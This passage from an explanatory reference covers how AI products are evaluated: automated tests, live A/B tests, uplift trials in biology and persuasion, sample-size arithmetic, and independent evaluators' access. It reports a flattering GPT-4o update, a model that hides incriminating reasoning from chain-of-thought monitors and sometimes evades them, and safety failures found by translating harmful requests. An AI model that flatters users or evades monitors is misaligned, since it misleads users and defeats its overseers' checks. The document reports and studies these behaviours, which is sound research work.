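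The A/B test failed despite having real users because it measured the wrong thing. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies, and product usage. People often enjoy flattery, so a more flattering model can do well on all three. OpenAI had also just trained the model on the same kind of ratings, so they were a poor way to detect the training's effects. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

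Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the experts. The experts were closest to the truth in this case, but one case can't show how reliable they are. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless. If they had doubts about most updates, their unease about this one would have been weak evidence of a problem.

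Replaying past conversations might have revealed the problem, since it would have produced many flattering replies. But someone would still have had to decide that flattery was a fault and tell the grader to look for it. Even the 20 categories that Williams and colleagues tracked a year later did not include one specifically for flattery.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had made it clear that something was wrong. The company changed ChatGPT's system instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

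It then promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B test results look good. It also said it would add tests for flattery to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

### Live tests and monitoring since 2025

Later releases reflect some of these promises. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published for the model's release that August, reported both automated and live tests for flattery. On fixed conversations, GPT-5's main chat model had a flattery score of 0.052, 64% lower than the latest GPT-4o's 0.145. In early live tests, flattery fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. These live tests measured how the model behaved, whereas the A/B test in April measured how much people liked it. In October, OpenAI added automated tests for emotional reliance,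 which had not been part of its release process in April.

Automated and live tests sometimes give different results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for an August update to ChatGPT, describes a test in which simulated users held long conversations about self-harm. The share of unsafe replies rose from 3.3% with the previous model to 9.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol, but live experiments showed no increase in undesirable replies. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate the difference.

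Either result could be misleading. OpenAI built the simulated conversations around cases that earlier models had handled badly, so a model could do worse on them without doing worse with ordinary users. But a live experiment can easily miss a change in the rate of unsafe replies, because they are so rare. If five in every 100,000 replies were unsafe on self-harm, close to the rate Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2, a developer would have to grade about 160,000 replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a tripling. For the same chance of detecting a 20% rise, it would need almost nine million from each. OpenAI reports the live result without a sample size, so it is hard to tell how reassuring it is.

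Monitoring after release covers far more conversations, and it caught the flattery in the GPT-4o update quickly because the flattery was obvious and widespread. But it would take more than a weekend to detect emotional dependence that develops over two months.

OpenAI now monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra in which the model operates tools, looking for signs that it is acting against its instructions. Both this monitoring and the company's replay tests rely partly on the model's chain of thought. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and that it can sometimes evade the monitors when testers tell it to.

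Live records include the user's next message, which a replay lacks. They also show whether people come back, how long they stay and what they complain about. But a developer could learn from them whether the woman stopped speaking to her sister only if she returned to ChatGPT and mentioned it.

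## What do experiments with human participants add, and where do they fall short?

An experiment can follow people after a chatbot's last reply, and can also show what they would have done without the chatbot.

### What random assignment establishes

Suppose customers who use a bank's debt-advice chatbot miss 4% of their loan payments, while other customers miss 8%. The chatbot may be helping, or well-organised people may be more likely to use it. If the bank instead offers the chatbot to a random half of its customers, the two halves will be similar on average in income, organisation and everything else, including traits nobody measured. Any later difference in missed payments beyond what chance would produce must come from the offer.

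The half of customers without the chatbot, the control group, shows what would have happened anyway. Because the bank counts missed payments, it would also notice if customers ignored good advice.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a trial can fail even with random assignment. People in the control group may use AI on their own, or the developer may update the model during the trial. A single trial is also evidence about only one model, one kind of participant and one task.

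### People who rate outputs and people who use them

An evaluation can involve people without testing how people use a system. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* gives the example of Google, which asked experts to judge whether its Gemini models answered 50 adversarial questions accurately. The experts did the job of an automated grader, and nobody measured what a person could do with the answers. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke harmful output, but they usually stop once it appears.

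To measure whether AI makes people more dangerous, the paper recommends comparing people who have ordinary tools such as web search, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. It defines two ratios:

Uplift = score of people with AI / score of people without AI

Synergy = score of people with AI / the higher of the two scores achieved separately

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices took a written test on human pathogens. They scored 10.4% with the internet and 41.3% when they also had AI models, while the models alone averaged 41.1%. Access to AI therefore roughly quadrupled the novices' scores (an uplift ratio of about 4), but novices with AI did no better than the average model alone (a synergy ratio of about 1).

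The uplift ratio is unreliable when few people succeed without AI. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite, which *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* treats as a sign that AI has made an impossible task possible. But if 5% of people could do the task alone, a control group of ten would have no successes about 60% of the time (0.95^10), and one success in the AI group would then look like a new capability.

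### Four designs

| Design | What researchers do | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift study | Give some people an AI system at random and compare what everyone achieves | Does access to AI change what people can do? |
| Simulated-use test | Have people do set tasks in a realistic copy of a product, often with a planted hazard | Do people notice dangers and avoid serious mistakes? |
| Field experiment | Randomly vary what real users receive | What does a change do in ordinary life? |
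| Longitudinal panel | Question or test the same people repeatedly | How do people change over months? |

The Oxford medical trial was an uplift study, and Anthropic's approval experiment was a simulated-use test. Researchers can also combine designs. In the trials of warm and flattering chatbots, for example, they randomly assigned people and then questioned them repeatedly over several weeks.

Field experiments avoid much of the artificiality of other studies, and companies could run more of them cheaply. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies. One pointed out that companies often release new features in stages anyway. If a company randomly chose who got a feature first, researchers could compare those users with the people still waiting. The researchers would have to measure something other than satisfaction,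 since OpenAI's live test of a flattering GPT-4o mostly showed that people liked it.

Schools have become a common setting for causal research on AI. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 papers that used randomised trials or similar methods, up from 20 in its March review. Only five of the new studies of student tools took place in American schools, and the review cautions against applying the results to all American schools.

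### Can AI help beginners in a biology laboratory?

AI developers worry that a chatbot could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 used the internet with AI tools blocked.

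Participants worked without human guidance in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The five tasks modelled stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the main measure was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence. Without a control group, the four successes might have looked like evidence that AI had made beginners dangerous. The trial found no sign that AI helped people finish, but two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, and the trial couldn't rule out a substantial effect. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so AI might have cut the rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

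Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI would make someone about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of at least some benefit. AI seemed to help most with growing cells. In that task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% without it, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but the same people appear at every step, so the 21 results are not independent. The researchers also chose the pooled analysis only after the trial.

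### What the automated tests had suggested

Written tests of biology had suggested a much larger effect. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that a leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports scores of 55% to 61% for the latest models working alone.

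Zhang and colleagues' study falls between a benchmark and a laboratory trial. Its 57 novices answered difficult questions and wrote code, sometimes for many hours, but did no practical work. On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI, compared with 22.2% for experts. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate across all tests, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of about 3.4 times.

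The apparent benefit therefore shrank as the task moved from a model answering questions, to a novice answering them, to a novice doing the work. The studies used different tasks and people, so they don't show exactly how much it shrank at each stage. Experts and experienced forecasters also overestimated the results of the laboratory trial, predicting that 12% of people would complete the core sequence without AI and 27% with it.

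One explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to convey in text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, and those who used the models more did not succeed more often. But in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis of the participants' conversations published in November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report that the models often gave incorrect advice and that missing hands-on skill was not the only barrier. They also report that the 2026 models gave more accurate advice than those of mid-2025.

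This affects how much reassurance the trial offers about current systems. Better models can't improve a person's manual skill, but they can stop recommending the wrong materials. Automated tests can track that improvement, and they are becoming more realistic. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a set of 100 tasks in which AI agents interpret raw results from routine experiments. Another trial would be needed to show whether better advice helps more beginners finish.

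### Persuading people, and getting them to pay

Experiments on persuasion found a large and immediate effect. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people held text conversations with a human or an AI, without being told which. In the policy experiments, participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for about 14 minutes and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political subject.

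The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and the AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than they did. Forty-three of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

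The AI normally sent 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made it wait 92 seconds and send about 55 words, it no longer did better than the coached debaters. A developer could therefore change how persuasive a product is by changing the length and speed of its replies, without retraining the model.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Software can count claims, so the experiment may have given developers an inexpensive way to screen new models for persuasiveness. The experiment also showed, as counting claims could not, that people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

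In the final experiment, 18 canvassers from a professional fundraising firm and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The money was real, but people might be much harder to persuade with £100 at stake. The canvassers also had to type every message because the website disabled pasting.

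The AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 by September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

The results may differ from those of the biology trial because a person can change their mind during a conversation, whereas participants in the biology trial still had laboratory work to do afterward. A model that supplies more arguments faster therefore has a direct advantage in persuasion.

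### How many people does a study need?

A study's power is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula for 80% power at the conventional 5% significance level is:

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two groups. Distinguishing a rate of 5% from one of 10% requires 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 people per group. At the stricter 0.5% significance level that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets for new causal claims, it requires about 730. The table gives the sample needed to detect a doubling at the conventional significance level.

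| Rate without AI | Rate with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | about 80 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | about 235,000 |

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a difference that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. They calculate that, because so few people succeeded, their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

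Whether Hong and colleagues' trial was too small depends on how large an effect would be worrying. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* argues that missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm. It recommends 95% power for the smallest effect that matters, and gives a fivefold increase as an example. A trial would need about 76 people per group to detect a rise from 5% to 25% with that power, and theirs had almost exactly that many. Their trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a fivefold increase but poor evidence against a doubling. Even a doubling could be serious, though, if thousands of people might attempt something catastrophic.

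Many uplift studies are small. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants. With that many people split evenly into two groups, a study could reliably detect an increase from a 5% success rate only if the rate rose to about 23%. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares earlier studies, lists a laboratory trial with eight participants and a pilot with ten. With five people in each group, a standard test would find a significant difference only if one group had at least four more successes than the other.

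Small studies can still be useful if researchers don't treat their results as conclusive. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should aim to describe in detail how people use AI, and that formal significance tests make little sense for them. Watching ten people closely can reveal that they photograph their equipment or trust a wrong answer. But a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs a rough idea of the effect's size. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard, takes a more modest position and asks developers to state what a small study lacked the statistical power to show.

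Rare harms are even harder to measure. If researchers watch 30,000 sessions and see no harm, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about one in 10,000, because a rate that high would produce 30,000 harmless sessions about 5% of the time (0.9999^30,000). At just under that rate, a service with ten million sessions a day would cause nearly 1,000 harms daily. The limit also holds only if the sessions are independent and resemble real use. If 300 volunteers held 100 sessions each, the result would be much weaker evidence about everyone else.

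Researchers would need three million harmless sessions to lower the limit to one in a million. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation cost about £2.80. At that rate, 30,000 sessions would cost £84,000 in participant payments alone, and three million would cost £8.4 million.

### Results arrive after the model has changed

The biology trial ended on 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published it the following February. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the trial, and the researchers gave it to the AI group. This kept the comparison up to date but meant that the trial tested a changing set of models.

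Developers can also change a model without changing its name. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing many more requests since a cybersecurity study using it was planned, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If that happens during a three-month trial, early and late participants use different systems.

People also change, and a beginner who struggles to get useful answers from a chatbot today may be good at it in six months. Control groups that don't use AI are becoming harder to find. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the control group's devices and network, yet four of the 76 people reported occasionally using AI for help with the study. Leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

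Delay matters less when a study measures something about people that changes slowly. If people stop reading permission requests after the fiftieth, a newer model probably won't get them to start again. But a result about how much a particular model can help a novice may be out of date by the time it is published.

### Who takes part, and what they pretend

Researchers can't recruit real bioterrorists, so they study students or professionals doing similar, safer work. These participants lack an attacker's motive and can quit when the task becomes tedious. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the trial, but did not let them study the tasks at home or ask anyone for help, as a determined attacker could. These restrictions make the trial underestimate the danger. Participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to build,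 so the trial overestimates the danger in that respect, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes testing whether the uplift AI gives people on a safe task predicts uplift on tasks more like the dangerous one. Researchers would first score the tasks on features such as complexity, required expertise and equipment. They could run these tests on a series of harmless tasks, but could never confirm that the results predict uplift in building a real weapon.

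Volunteers also differ from the people most likely to suffer harm. Someone who signs up for paid online studies may be more comfortable with chatbots than the average person, and less isolated than someone who talks to one all night. If researchers exclude people with serious mental illness to protect them, the trial's average result is weak evidence of how the chatbot affects that group.

Participants' expectations can also affect the results. People usually know whether they have an AI model, so they may try harder because they are confident in it, or become careless because they trust it. Hackenburg and colleagues could avoid this problem because both groups saw only text from an unnamed partner. Most uplift studies can't hide the AI in this way, but the people who assess the results can still work without knowing who had it.

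### What researchers may not do to people

A trial is easiest to justify when researchers do not know which version of a chatbot is better for the participants. They could not ethically assign suicidal teenagers to a chatbot they expected to encourage self-harm, but they could test whether an added safeguard helps, keeping clinicians on hand and stopping early if people got worse. Stronger protections, however, make the trial less like the situation of a teenager using a chatbot alone.

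Some studies also depend on withholding information from participants. Testers who knew that a dangerous command was coming would have watched for it, and people who knew they were talking to a machine might have argued back. An ethics committee has to decide whether what a study could teach justifies the concealment. A university committee and a review board at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, approved the persuasion experiments.

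Publishing these experiments also carries risks. Hong and colleagues asked biosecurity and national-security advisers to consider whether publishing could help attackers. Hackenburg and colleagues released their data but withheld nearly all the conversations, partly because they contained personal information and partly because someone could use them to train more persuasive models. This precaution is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from checking how the researchers' software identified claims in those conversations.

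### Are automated tests the only practical method for rare, severe harms?

A defender of automated testing could cite these difficulties in its favor. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in a million, no affordable trial will detect it. Ethics committees will not allow researchers to provoke such harm in vulnerable people, and the company will have replaced the model before a trial's results arrive. Software can put a new model through a million dangerous conversations before release. When the output itself is dangerous, a developer should fix it without waiting for a trial.

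But a harm can be rare because the situation that leads to it is rare, and researchers can create that situation, as Anthropic did in its approval experiment.

Suppose automated tests show that a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of medicine in one reply in 50,000. Researchers then show such a reply to 200 volunteers in an invented scenario, and 60 of them (30%) say they would follow it. The estimated rate of harm is one in about 167,000 replies (1/50,000 × 0.3). Researchers who only observed ordinary conversations would need about 500,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such harm.

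Experiments with human participants can estimate how many people follow bad advice, but the estimate's accuracy depends on how realistic the study is. People may be more alert in a study than at home, or more willing to accept a hypothetical pill than a real one. Still, a rough estimate is better than assuming that everyone follows bad advice or that nobody does.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests another way to combine the methods. Researchers would use past trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift:

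Predicted uplift = b₁ × benchmark 1 + b₂ × benchmark 2 + …

The developer would run the benchmarks on each new model and bring in human participants only for spot checks or when the prediction crossed a danger threshold. This would keep most of the speed of automated testing and tie its scores to results from people.

The weights are hard to estimate because there are so few trials. The paper lists fewer than ten public sources of results on harmful tasks, and they differ in their tasks, scoring and control groups. In one, people who drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons scored 2.5 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it. This result contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to that model. In another, teams planning an attack did slightly worse with AI. A formula based mainly on written plans would probably have overestimated success in the laboratory,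 so developers would need separate formulas for writing and for practical work.

Staged situations and forecasts don't help much when the harm depends on how a vulnerable person responds over weeks. Researchers can't give a delusional person a harmful reply to see what happens, and they have no past trials of that kind to build a forecasting formula from. In those cases, developers have to rely on automated tests for known warning signs, and on reports from patients, families and clinicians to learn what to test for.

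## What do independent evaluators add, and what access do they need?

When developers learn from patients and clinicians which harms to test for, people outside the company already help decide what it tests. Independent evaluators can do this more systematically and can also check the company's own results. Whether they also learn how people behave depends on their method.

### Who runs the test and what it measures

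Four evaluations from earlier in this reference fill the four possible combinations.

| Who runs the test | Measures only the system | Also measures what people do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Refusal scores in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic's experiment on approving dangerous commands |
| An independent evaluator | Common Sense Media's assessment of ChatGPT for Teens | The Oxford trial of medical chatbots |

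Common Sense Media's assessment belongs in the first column because its testers were only playing teenagers.

If an outside group had repeated Anthropic's approval experiment with the same commands and similar testers, it would probably have found that people stopped about the same share of dangerous commands. But it could also have chosen subtler commands, and it would have had no product decision that depended on the result.

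If OpenAI had recruited teenagers to do their homework in study mode, it would have learned how many of them press "Show me the answer". That information comes from having participants, regardless of who recruits them.

Some studies don't fit neatly into either row. MIT and OpenAI ran the four-week trial of ChatGPT together, so the university researchers had a partner with access to the product, but the company also took part in the work.

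### Choosing the question and publishing the answer

An independent evaluator can ask questions that the developer has overlooked or would rather avoid. In April 2025, OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery. Its help pages did not mention the delay in parental alerts until after Common Sense Media had checked for them.

Freedom to publish matters because readers see only the results that someone releases. Suppose half of a company's safety tests have favourable results, and it publishes 90% of those but only 30% of the unfavourable ones. Three-quarters of the published results would then be favourable, which would mislead readers even if every result were accurate. An outside evaluator who needs the company's permission to publish can't correct this.

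Many outside evaluators depend on the company whose model they test. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) explains that external tests usually happen because a developer invites or pays an evaluator, and that the developer controls the terms either way. The paper cites reports of developers withholding details of a model and allowing very little time for testing. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have an interest in more work for independent evaluators, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes the same limits on access, information and time.

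Independent evaluators can also reach people whom a developer's tests leave out. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that thousands of people are willing to look for risks, far more than any company hires. But *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites a review in which people from the Global South were consistently underrepresented among those who evaluate AI's effects on society.

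Working outside a company also doesn't guarantee a different point of view. Kalkar and colleagues cite research on the close ties between evaluators and developers' staff, who often share friends, professional networks and ideas about which AI risks matter. An evaluator with no financial tie to OpenAI may still overlook the same things OpenAI does.

### Can a test find a harm that isn't on its list?

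Software that attacks a model usually works through a list of harms that somebody wrote beforehand. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, accepts that software searches such a list faster and more cheaply than people do, but disputes that it can therefore replace them.

A list of harms reflects the language, laws and experience of the people who wrote it. A test built from that list will rarely reveal a harm they omitted. More computing power won't help, because the software running the test would still search only for the listed harms.

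Gaikwad supports this with cases from other fields. In the early 1990s, cryptographers judged security systems by their mathematics, but almost all the fraud at cash machines came from faulty implementation and human procedures. From 1977 to 1993, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials, so doctors had data mainly about men. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. In this case, the problem continued even though researchers had documented it in 2005.

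Gaikwad also ran a small experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, a model that anyone can download. A translation program converted 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard English test set, into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Another model labelled none of the 75 replies in English unsafe, but 35 of the 375 in the other languages (9.3%).

Chance looks like an unlikely explanation (p = 0.0013), but the statistical test treats the 375 replies as independent. They came from the same 75 requests, and no language had more than eight unsafe replies, so all 35 unsafe replies could have come from as few as eight requests. Gaikwad warns that no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba replies and that errors by the translator or the grader could explain some of the difference. The model was also small and about two years old.

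Other evidence supports the same conclusion, although some of it is hard to interpret. Gaikwad cites a method that found up to 195% more safety failures in non-English conversations than in English ones, but the non-English tests had several turns and the English tests only one, which could explain part of the difference. UbuntuGuard, a benchmark built from questions by 155 African experts, gives more direct support. It found that English-centred tests overstated how safe models were in African languages.

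The experiment shows that a test can miss failures in languages it doesn't cover. It does not show that HarmBench's list lacked a kind of harm, since every request came from that list. Once a person had decided to add languages, software found the failures in about two hours on a laptop. A stronger test would compare an automated attacker using an English list with evaluators who live where the system is used. Gaikwad says the argument would fail if the attacker found local harms at the same rate as the evaluators did.

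The automated audit in OpenAI's deployment simulation is a partial counterexample, because it would have caught calculator hacking before anyone was tracking it. Software can therefore find some unlisted faults if it has enough real conversations to search, but it can only search what people send. Gaikwad similarly objects to relying on reports after release, because databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news.

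The argument supports hiring evaluators with different backgrounds, but not necessarily independent ones. A developer's employee in Nairobi may notice a harm that an outside evaluator in San Francisco would miss. A longer list of harmful outputs, in any number of languages, would also still leave out approval fatigue, which is a problem with the user's attention rather than the model's output.

### The case for testing by developers

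Developers have information that outsiders lack, including records of how people use their products. In OpenAI's research, recent private conversations predicted a model's behaviour more accurately than the public WildChat collection did. Developers can also test a model before release, in time to prevent harm. And they can change one part of a product at a time, which Common Sense Media could not do with ChatGPT.

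Privacy is a strong reason not to hand over those records. Someone who told ChatGPT about an eating disorder did not agree to let a university read the conversation, and removing a name may not hide who wrote it. An outsider with wide access could also leak trade secrets. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* describes such leaks as unlikely, but adds that outside testing can take up company staff time.

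*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers may fear legal trouble or a damaged reputation if an evaluator finds something improper. It suggests agreed procedures for publishing findings and removing sensitive details. The public has less reason to sympathise with this fear than with the privacy concern, because it may most need to know the findings that embarrass developers.

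These points show why developers should test their own systems, but they are weaker reasons to leave all testing to developers. In April 2025, OpenAI had its usage data and a live experiment and still released the flattering update. Each concern also applies to only some kinds of access. For example, the privacy of past conversations is no reason to stop an outsider from testing a new warning on volunteers.

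### Matching access to the question

| Access | What an outsider could learn | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Whether alerts, age checks and other safeguards work as described | Which part of the product caused a failure |
| Programming interface (API) | How well people do with a particular model | How the consumer product's own features change the result |
| Unreleased model | Whether a new version behaves worse than the old one | How the public will use it |
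| Interface variants | Whether a button, warning or voice changes what people do | Effects of features the company will not vary |
| Usage logs | How often a behaviour occurs and how many users it reaches | What people did after the conversation |
| Consenting users' histories | How one person's conversations changed over months | What happened to people who did not volunteer |

Debates about access often focus on the model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* cites the argument that many rigorous audits require more than sending a model messages and reading its replies. Someone looking for hidden abilities may need a version without safeguards, or a view of the model's internal activity. Neither would help much in studying approval fatigue, which requires a working product, willing users and permission to vary the approval prompts.

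Kalkar and colleagues distinguish information about how a developer built a system from information about what happens when people use it. The developer keeps the first kind. The hospital, school or employer that uses the system often has the second kind, but frequently nobody collects it. An evaluator could therefore have complete access to a developer's files and still not know whether nurses ignore a chatbot's warnings.

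The organisation using a system may not have the information that the developer holds. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside company for data from its automated system. When state auditors asked for that data, the agency failed to supply it completely, credibly or on time, which delayed the audits. Kalkar and colleagues want the law to require developers to share what an evaluator needs to test a system in use.

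They also propose a way to decide how much access is enough. The evaluator would first write down the question, the version of the system, the people it affects and the evidence needed. A separate body would check that the request was proportionate, and an arbitrator would settle disputes. If the company still withheld important information, the evaluator could report that there was too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so the company could not pass the evaluation by withholding it.

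They borrow part of this from the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on large online platforms. Under the act, researchers must show that they need the data they request, and platforms can offer an alternative. The same approach could suit chatbot logs. An outsider would not have to read any conversations to learn whether replies that encourage emotional reliance reach many users once or a few users constantly. OpenAI could run the outsider's analysis on its own computers and release only the number of accounts that received one such reply, two to ten, or more than ten. It would have to keep conversations linked to accounts long enough to count the replies, which carries its own privacy risk.

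*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports solid agreement among academics that secure facilities can allow deeper scrutiny with limited loss of security. It also notes a gap between possible and existing facilities.

To study the interface, an independent researcher would need the developer to show different versions to different people, as companies already do in A/B tests. The researcher could choose what to measure, such as whether parents read an alert in time, while the company's software assigned the versions. The researcher would still need the families' consent, because agreeing to use an app does not mean agreeing to a study of how a parent responds to a child's crisis.

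### What public access has made possible

Independent evaluators have learned a great deal without special access. Common Sense Media created ordinary accounts and found that parental alerts did not arrive. The Oxford researchers needed models they could offer to volunteers, but they did not need an unreleased version or anyone's private records.

The experiment in which people gave up AI assistants needed only volunteers and a browser extension, and *DelusionEval* used people's own chat histories. Kirk and colleagues could adjust the warmth of Llama 3.1 because Meta lets anyone download it.

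Public access is less useful for measuring how common a problem is. An outsider who finds ten dangerous replies cannot tell whether they are ten in a thousand or ten in a billion, because only the developer knows how many replies its model gave.

### Suspended accounts and legal threats

Developers' terms of service can forbid testing that would reveal faults. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* says that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Researchers who study human-interaction risk are especially vulnerable to this, because a tester who plays a suicidal teenager sends the same messages as a real suicidal teenager, and a tester who asks for dangerous advice may look like someone who wants it. Volunteers who use their own accounts in a study could lose them too.

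In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour, a promise to protect people who test AI systems in the public interest. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* compares this with the protection already given to people who look for security flaws in software. A promise not to sue would not be enough by itself, because a developer could still suspend a researcher's account before the study is finished.

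A safe harbour needs a way to tell researchers from people who only claim to be researchers. Registering each project in advance would be simple, but a company could then treat the registered accounts differently. A test of crisis alerts would therefore work better under a rule that judges researchers afterwards by their conduct, such as whether they avoided other users' data and reported serious faults promptly.

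*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also uses "safe harbour" to mean protection for the company under audit, which could receive a lower penalty if it finds a violation, discloses it promptly and fixes it. That might encourage companies to invite auditors, but it would not protect a researcher who tests a product uninvited.

### What laws require

The main rules call for outside review more often than for tests with people.

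| Rule | Outside review | Tests with people |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Yes, for developers that sign | Optional |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit from 2028 | Not required |
| California SB 813 | Voluntary | Not required |
| California AB 1405 | Sets rules for auditors | Not required |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. Developers can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. Charnock and colleagues quote its instruction to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The code mentions uplift studies as one possible method, along with others such as benchmarks and simulations, so a developer can meet it without recruiting participants. It also calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators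 but doesn't define this in practical terms. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* tries to fill that gap with a scale of access levels.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. From 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted documents, but can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

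These terms are strong, but the auditor checks only whether the company has complied with the law's requirements for managing catastrophic risk, which include publishing a safety plan and following it. A catastrophic risk has to involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a chatbot slowly made a million people more isolated, no single incident would meet that definition. A company could also pass the audit with a plan that contained no study of its users.

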